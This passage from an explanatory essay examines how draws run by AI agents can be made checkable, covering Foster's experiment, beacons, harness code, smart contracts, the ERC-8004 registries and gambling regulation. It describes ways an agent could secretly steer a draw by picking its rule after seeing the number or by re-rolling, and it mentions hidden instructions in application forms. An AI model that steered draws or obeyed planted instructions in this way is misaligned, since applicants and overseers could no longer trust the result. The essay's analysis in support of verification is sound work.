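Foster's tool returned a number with no signature or proof. Foster's software computed each number from a fixed seed, the decision's identifier and a count of the requests, so a reader can recompute them all from the archived materials. That is good practice for an experiment but would not satisfy applicant 9, because Foster chose the seeds. They look like the date with two digits added, such as 2026101701. A lottery operator who did the same would be choosing the winners, and an outsider might guess the seed.

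The models also decided how a number became a letter. They nearly always chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. In most of the remaining cases, they chose it if the number fell in an equally wide band at the top of the range. Either rule is fair if the model fixes it before seeing the number. But at even odds the two rules always give opposite letters, so a model that picks its rule after seeing the number can choose the letter.

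At even odds, Gemma's answers fitted the mirror rule in 201 of 480 decisions. It still chose the named letter 48.5 per cent of the time, so nothing suggests it was steering. But someone with a log of only the number and the answer could not rule out steering in any single decision.

The models also rarely re-rolled. They could ask for up to four numbers but asked for more than one in only 47 of 48,600 decisions, and nobody in the experiment stood to gain from a second try.

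An agent has to do more to use a beacon than to use this tool, because it has to name a future round, wait for it and then follow the rule it published. A model that reliably makes one quick call may be less reliable over a procedure that takes a day, and Foster's experiment can't show whether that is the case.

### Four ways to require a checkable draw

The simplest method is for the college to instruct its agent to use the drand round the college has announced. In Foster's experiment, models failed to call the tool in 34 of 16,200 decisions, which suggests that current models would nearly always call it. But nobody in that experiment tried to stop them, as an applicant might by hiding an instruction in an application form. Applicant 9 also can't see the agent's instructions or tell from the result whether the agent followed them.

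Running the draw in fixed code is stronger than letting the agent choose whether to call a tool. A language model acts through surrounding software that turns its output into actions, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the harness. Foster told the models that their final answer, "rather than a tool result", was the decision. With fixed code, the harness instead fetches the beacon value at a set step and computes the winners, and the model only announces them.

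This protects the college from its agent, but applicants still have to trust the college, whose staff can edit the code. Applicants benefit only if the college also publishes the program and the round number before the draw, so that they can rerun it.

A smart contract can run a draw using code that the organiser doesn't control. Chan and colleagues think this kind of software is the most promising commitment device for agents in the short term. One agent writes a contract that pays another under stated conditions, and the second agent can read the contract before relying on it. A lottery contract can hold the prize and release it only after checking a VRF proof, so the agent running the lottery can't award the prize without the draw.

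This works when the prize is on a blockchain. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's appearance, which a contract can't inspect. A course place has the same problem. The contract could record that applicant 11 won, but an admissions office would still have to let them in. The contract would also need outside data to check things such as eligibility. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a service feeding web data to a contract can show which website the data came from but not whether the website was right.

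Few agents seem to work under such constraints yet. Ethereum offers accounts that give an agent limited, revocable permissions instead of a private key that can sign anything. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, searched 560 repositories of blockchain-agent code and found two that mentioned these accounts.

The remaining option is a rule backed by a person or institution, such as a marketplace's terms of service or an ordinary contract. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can impose such a rule. If one organisation runs every agent, it can impose any rule it likes. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules, and the platform could make checkable draws a condition of entry. On the open internet, no central authority can require anything.

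However, Reid and colleagues focus on agents dealing with other agents and leave out failures in which a human breaks the agreed rules. Applicant 9 is a person dealing with an agent, and mainly fears that somebody at the college will break the rules.

A contract that promises an honest draw is hard to enforce without evidence when a draw is dishonest. A published round number and program provide that evidence. The contract also strengthens the commitment protocol, because it can penalise an operator who refuses to reveal a committed value.

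### A public registry of checks

Agents from different organisations often have no shared platform or contract. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for such agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It defines three public registries: an identity registry that lists agents, a reputation registry that collects feedback about them, and a validation registry that records independent checks of their work.

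Ethereum's specification describes a check as follows:

1. The agent's owner or operator files a request that names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs of the job, with a hash of that data.
2. The named validator, and nobody else, answers with a number from 0 to 100. A validator that only passes or fails work uses 100 and 0. It can attach a link to its evidence.
3. The registry stores the answer, where other people and programs can look it up.

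A validator could be a group that reruns the job and loses a deposit if it lies, a program that checks a mathematical proof, a service built on sealed hardware, or a trusted judge. Rerunning a lottery's sorting program would be one of the easier jobs for any of them.

But the registry can't make an agent submit its draws. The agent's owner decides whether to file a request and picks the validator. A validator can post a new answer to an old request. The standard doesn't cover deposits or penalties, so the value of a score of 100 depends entirely on who gave it. Even an honest validator would miss re-rolling if it only reran the arithmetic.

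The validation registry in ERC-8004 had seen little or no use by the autumn of 2026. ERC-8004 reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base in data up to 13 May. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 identity registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September, but they measured only the identity and reputation registries, which they call the two with activity.

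The other two registries are a poor substitute. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one working service. The reviews were worse, because although owners can't review an agent from their own address, anyone can create more addresses, and faking or ruining a reputation cost a few cents or less.

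| Blockchain | Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid review once these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Honest reviews would not help much with lotteries either. Applicants can't tell from the result whether the agent re-rolled, so their ratings would mostly reflect whether they won.

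### What gambling regulators require

In Britain, section 89 of the Gambling Act 2005, headed *Remote operating licence*, lets the regulator set standards for systems that generate results in remote gambling and attach those standards to operators' licences.

The Gambling Commission's RTS 7 requires results to be "acceptably random", and several of its other rules prohibit specific attacks on draws. Operators must use random numbers in the order they receive them and may not discard any, which rules out re-rolling. The only exception is a number outside the range the game needs, which they must log and investigate as an error. Operators may not move prizes hidden on a map during play, which rules out the evil host from Bulls-and-Cows. They also may not change the rules or odds while a game is open for bets, except as the game's own rules provide.

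If a lottery takes its result from an outside event, RTS 7 requires the event to be unpredictable, beyond the operator's influence, and publicly available for others to verify. Its example is events reported in the press. A drand round named in advance appears to meet these requirements too.

These rules apply to results, whatever software produces them. A licensed operator who let a language model name the winners would have to show that its picks were random. The measurements of models without tools suggest that this is close to impossible. But the rules cover only gambling, so they don't apply to a free draw for course places, an expense audit or most other draws an agent might run.

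Under RTS 7, operators must be able to demonstrate randomness but do not have to give players a proof. Instead, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires an approved laboratory to test a random number generator statistically before release, and to test each new game by checking its mathematics, reading its source code and playing it. Many operators also need an annual audit of how they test and update their games.

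The operator chooses the laboratory and agrees on the scope of the work with it, much as an agent's owner picks a validator under ERC-8004. Unlike the owner, the operator must choose from an approved list, which stops it from hiring a friend.

Testing before release can't show what code runs later, which is the weakness Eddie Tipton exploited. The strategy partly covers this by requiring operators to monitor live games and compare actual payouts with expected ones. Monitoring would catch a game that keeps too much money, but not a lottery that pays the right total to the operator's friends.

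### What training can add

Developers can train the model itself instead of changing what surrounds it. One of several possible goals is to draw faithfully from stated odds, which *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* and *Sample What You Say*, both mentioned earlier, set out to achieve. Success would help in simulations and in games against an opponent, where unpredictability is enough, but it would not give applicant 9 a way to check the draw.

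Drawing at random is also an awkward skill to teach a model. If it should name each of twenty applicants 5 per cent of the time, the answer "applicant 4" is neither right nor wrong, so many answers have to be scored together. Training that rewards single correct answers may well make models worse at this. Reasoning did make Qwen3.8 worse in Foster's odds task, where its error without the tool was 9.1 points when it answered at once and 18.4 when it reasoned first.

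Teaching a model to follow a checkable procedure looks easier. According to Reid and colleagues, agents have improved fastest in software engineering, where a program can verify the outcome and errors surface quickly. Draws can be verified in the same way, because a program can check an agent's log to see whether the agent published the entrant list before naming a round, named the round before its value existed and then used that round. Foster's experiments suggest that the hard part would be getting a model to keep following the procedure when it has found an argument for a particular winner.

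A third possible goal is a native private state, which would let a model hold a hidden choice without writing it down. The impossibility theorem means training alone can't provide this, because the model needs somewhere outside the visible transcript to keep the choice. Developers could build a model that carries hidden information from one turn to the next, but it is an open question whether such a model could learn to keep a secret reliably.

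Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain independence, and that the surrounding system has to provide the assurance. Many of them work on blockchains and recommend tools from that field, so their remedy deserves some caution. Their diagnosis seems right for draws, though, because Applicant 9 can check a beacon round but not the agent's disposition. Chan and colleagues add that if a commitment exists only in an agent's weights, the user can shut the agent down before it acts.

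The best argument for training agents to use verifiable draws is that the operator doesn't control the training. A college that wants to cheat can rewrite its agent's instructions and code, but the model's developer trained the weights. An agent that refused to draw again, or that told applicants how many times it had drawn, would hinder a dishonest operator in a way that the operator's own workflow could not. The effect would be modest, since the operator could switch to a more compliant model or pick the winners by hand.

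Training also matters where no enforcement exists. Most people who ask a chat assistant to pick a name have no workflow, contract or regulator governing the request. The assistant's response depends on the model's default behavior, such as whether it calls a tool, says that its pick isn't random, or suggests a method the others in the group could check. The college has much more at stake and can set the procedure in code, so it has little reason to rely on the model's defaults.

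### If nobody checks

Most people will never verify a signature. Chan and colleagues point out that people rarely read terms of service online, ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complicated, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. A proof that nobody examines might even do harm, for the reason Alex gave about signed random numbers.

With a shared draw, however, one person who checks protects everybody, because all the applicants depend on the same round, list and rule. If each of the college's twenty applicants independently has a 5 per cent chance of rerunning the draw, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. In a lottery with 1,000 entrants, a 1 per cent chance each makes at least one check practically certain. Losers have a motive to check, and a cheater can't know in advance who will do so.

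Small draws are therefore the most vulnerable. If each of the twenty applicants has only a 1 per cent chance of checking, the chance that anyone checks is 18 per cent. Small lotteries in Britain also get less professional scrutiny. Those that take no more than £250,000 a year in remote entries don't have to send their random number generator to an approved laboratory, though they must be able to show the Gambling Commission that it meets the standard.

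Online casino bets are different again, because each proof covers only one player's bet. If players check one bet in a hundred and the casino cheats on a hundred bets at random, it has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But a casino that can see who has opened its verification page can cheat only the players who haven't, which makes it less likely to be caught.

Software can do much of this work. An applicant's assistant could fetch the beacon value, run the college's program and report a mismatch in seconds, as long as it runs the program rather than just reading the announcement and declaring it valid. A newspaper, a student union or a rival lottery could run the same check for everyone.

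People can also check a verifiable draw long after it happens. If the lotteries had published the seed and program for the draws that Eddie Tipton rigged, anyone who grew suspicious could have reproduced them at home years later, without Wisconsin's old machines.
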